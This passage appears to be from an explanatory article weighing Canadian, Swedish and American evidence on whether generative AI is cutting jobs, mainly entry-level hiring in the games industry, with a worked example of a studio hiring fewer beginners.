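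Statistics Canada has found less evidence that AI is reducing employment. In January, Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, reported that employment had generally grown since November 2022, regardless of jobs' exposure to AI. In November, the agency again found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics (2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy would explain that better than AI would.

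This doesn't rule out an effect in games. By Mehdi and colleagues' count, video games, publishing, film and music together make up only 1% of the Canadian workforce, so even a severe fall in hiring at game studios would barely move a national average.

A Swedish study uses the design that would best suit research on games jobs. It covers the country's entire workforce from 2019 to June 2025 and compares people within the same employer, so a company that cuts every department equally doesn't distort the result. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed ones, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. The economist Magnus Lodefalk said the drop was especially clear in software development and customer service, both of which game companies need. The researchers attributed the overall fall in job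 adverts mainly to the economy.

The estimates for young workers range from little or nothing in Canada to 6.5% in Sweden and 19% in the United States. Some of that spread comes from the methods, since the Swedish comparison within employers is stricter than the American headline figure and stops a year earlier. An effect on entry-level hiring in exposed jobs seems more likely than not, but its size is very uncertain. A large fall in total employment would probably have shown up by now.

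### Fewer beginners on a team of the same size

Such an effect could be large for beginners and still hard to see in the industry's totals. If one in ten British games workers were aged 22 to 25 and the full American gap applied to all of them, the shortfall would be about 860 jobs out of 45,240, or 2%. Ordinary year-to-year changes in employment could easily hide a shortfall of that size.

A drop in beginner hiring would be even harder for Buser to see. A team of 200 might lose 20 people a year and replace them with 12 beginners and eight experienced developers. If, after adopting AI, it hired four beginners and 16 experienced developers each year instead, 24 fewer beginners would get jobs there over three years. The team would still have 200 people, its managers would not have set out to remove anyone, and Buser could truthfully cite it as another example of AI "bolted on to the existing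 team".

Most of the evidence points to reduced hiring rather than dismissals. In the American payroll data, young people in AI-exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people were having more trouble getting highly exposed jobs, while workers continued to lose or leave those jobs at close to the rate elsewhere. The difficulty getting hired dates from 2019, so AI can't be the whole cause. The Globe and Mail describes a Harvard working paper in which firms that adopted AI hired fewer people but kept their existing staff, because they needed senior employees to check the software's work.

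Game studios may also stop hiring graduates, whether or not they use AI, because they can choose among experienced developers who have been laid off. GDC's surveys found that many laid-off developers still had no new job. At Capcom's parent company, the number of people under 30 was already falling before the company started using AI testing agents. A drop in junior hiring would therefore be weak evidence that AI is taking jobs, unless the drop was clearly larger in the tasks that AI had taken over.

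Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI in California, where many American game companies are based. Employers there can dismiss permanent staff much more easily than Capcom or Square Enix can in Japan.
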